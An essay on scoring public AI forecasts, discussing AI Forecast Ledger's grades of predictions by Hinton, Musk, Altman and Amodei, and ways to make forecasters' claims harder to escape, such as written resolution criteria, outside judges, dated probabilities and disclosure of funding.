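The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts, explains them, and grades its own scenario. Sarma and colleagues call such revisions a healthy sign. But the revisions have also hurt the group, because several newspapers exaggerated how far it had moved its dates. A forecaster who never revises in public avoids that kind of coverage.

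Some scorekeepers grade forecasters who haven't agreed to take part. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects "the loudest public predictions about AI". By 4 September, it had graded five of its 11 forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were predictions by Hinton about radiologists, Musk about AI smarter than any human, Altman about agents joining the workforce and Amodei about AI writing 90% of code.

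AI Forecast Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with correctly forecasting that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but he hadn't said it would probably happen. In a 2022 record of their disagreement about how likely this was, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave Yudkowsky's probability as at least 16% and his own as 8%. Yudkowsky was closer. At 16%, his Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored better than both.

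The compilers tested Hinton's forecast by checking whether the number of radiologists had fallen. It rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Their verdict holds, but his claim was about performance rather than jobs. He hadn't supplied a test, so the compilers had to invent one years after the deadline.

The site shows its tests, evidence and past verdicts, including one that it withdrew for regrading the day after entering it. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdicts. Grok is an awkward choice because Musk's company makes it and the site grades Musk's claims.

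Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, takes corrections from readers on her list of predictions. One forecaster pointed out that a prediction on the list hadn't expired yet and had come with a probability of about 75%. Another reader asked where she had found the date for a different prediction, and she replaced the entry. Mistakes like these are easy to make when forecasters scatter their claims across interviews and social media.

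Metaculus avoids most of these problems by collecting probabilities under written rules and scoring everyone automatically. But its users chose to be scored, so they probably cared about accuracy already. The best-known claims come from people who don't take part. None of the heads of the large AI companies seems to keep a public, scored record of forecasts, and neither do prominent doubters such as Yann LeCun. Gary Marcus is a partial exception, since he has made bets and dated predictions that others can grade.

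If record-keepers count only specific claims, such as Amodei's 90%, and readers remember only the misses, keeping score gives executives a perverse incentive to be vague.

### Making claims harder to escape

The easiest way to improve a claim is to state its resolution criteria when making it. Months after Amodei's deadline, readers of jessicata's review were still arguing about whether he had meant lines of code or economically useful code, which he could have made clear in one sentence. Guive Assadi did much better in 2025 with a forecast that official statistics will settle. "In order to get credit (or blame)", he gave a less than 30% chance that US unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years.

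Written criteria prevent a forecaster from changing the meaning of a claim after the deadline, but she can still choose an easy test, as OpenAI arguably did with its research intern. She can also write precise criteria only for minor predictions and make the important ones in interviews.

An outside judge addresses the conflict of interest that forecasters have when they grade their own forecasts. Altman's prediction of a system he would consider AGI plainly needs one, because the test is his own opinion. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A company can get round an outside judge by picking a sympathetic one, or by controlling when the claim is submitted, as OpenAI could under its 2025 agreement with Microsoft. Even a good judge can do little with a vague claim except invent a test for it, as AI Forecast Ledger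 did.

Forecasters can replace words such as "could" and "as soon as" with probabilities for several dates. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, along with probabilities for other years. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people in most jobs at a lower cost than a human, with more powerful jobs counting for more. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 80% by 2040, others can start scoring her at the end of 2028 instead of waiting for 2033. Her scores for the different dates would be closely related, but she would still be penalised for overstating the probabilities for early dates.

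An executive whose forecasts are scored could protect herself by keeping her numbers near 50%, or by publishing cautious numbers and speaking more boldly on stage. Readers can at least catch the second by comparing her published numbers with her speeches. If she publishes a 15% chance of AGI by 2028 and tells an audience that it is coming by 2028, she has publicly contradicted herself.

Disclosing financial interests is meant to help readers allow for bias. OpenAI paid to develop the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Sceptics can have financial interests too. LeCun, for example, runs a start-up built on the idea that language models are the wrong approach.

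Disclosing a financial interest can backfire, however. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Most readers already know that chief executives own shares in their companies, so disclosing it would probably add little. Disclosure would be more useful from forecasters and evaluators whose funding readers don't know about.

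None of these measures helps much if the evidence stays inside the company. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI developers share internal productivity figures and logs of code changes with regulators or evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. This would let outsiders check claims about AI doing AI research. They expect individual companies to be reluctant, because the first to share might help its competitors or attract regulators' attention. But even a company that shares can redact the important figures, as Anthropic did with METR's report, or stop measuring something that has become embarrassing.

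Evaluators also need to test the same version of a system that the public gets. Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, specially tuned for conversation, to a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the model Meta released, so its outside score was weak evidence of how well the released model would perform.

None of the five remedies works on someone who never makes a specific claim. Record-keepers could discourage this by asking public figures for a definition, a date and a probability, and publishing "declined to answer" beside the names of those who refuse. Governments have more leverage. If a company argues for a policy on the grounds that AGI is close, officials can ask for a date and a probability, and give the argument no weight until the company answers.
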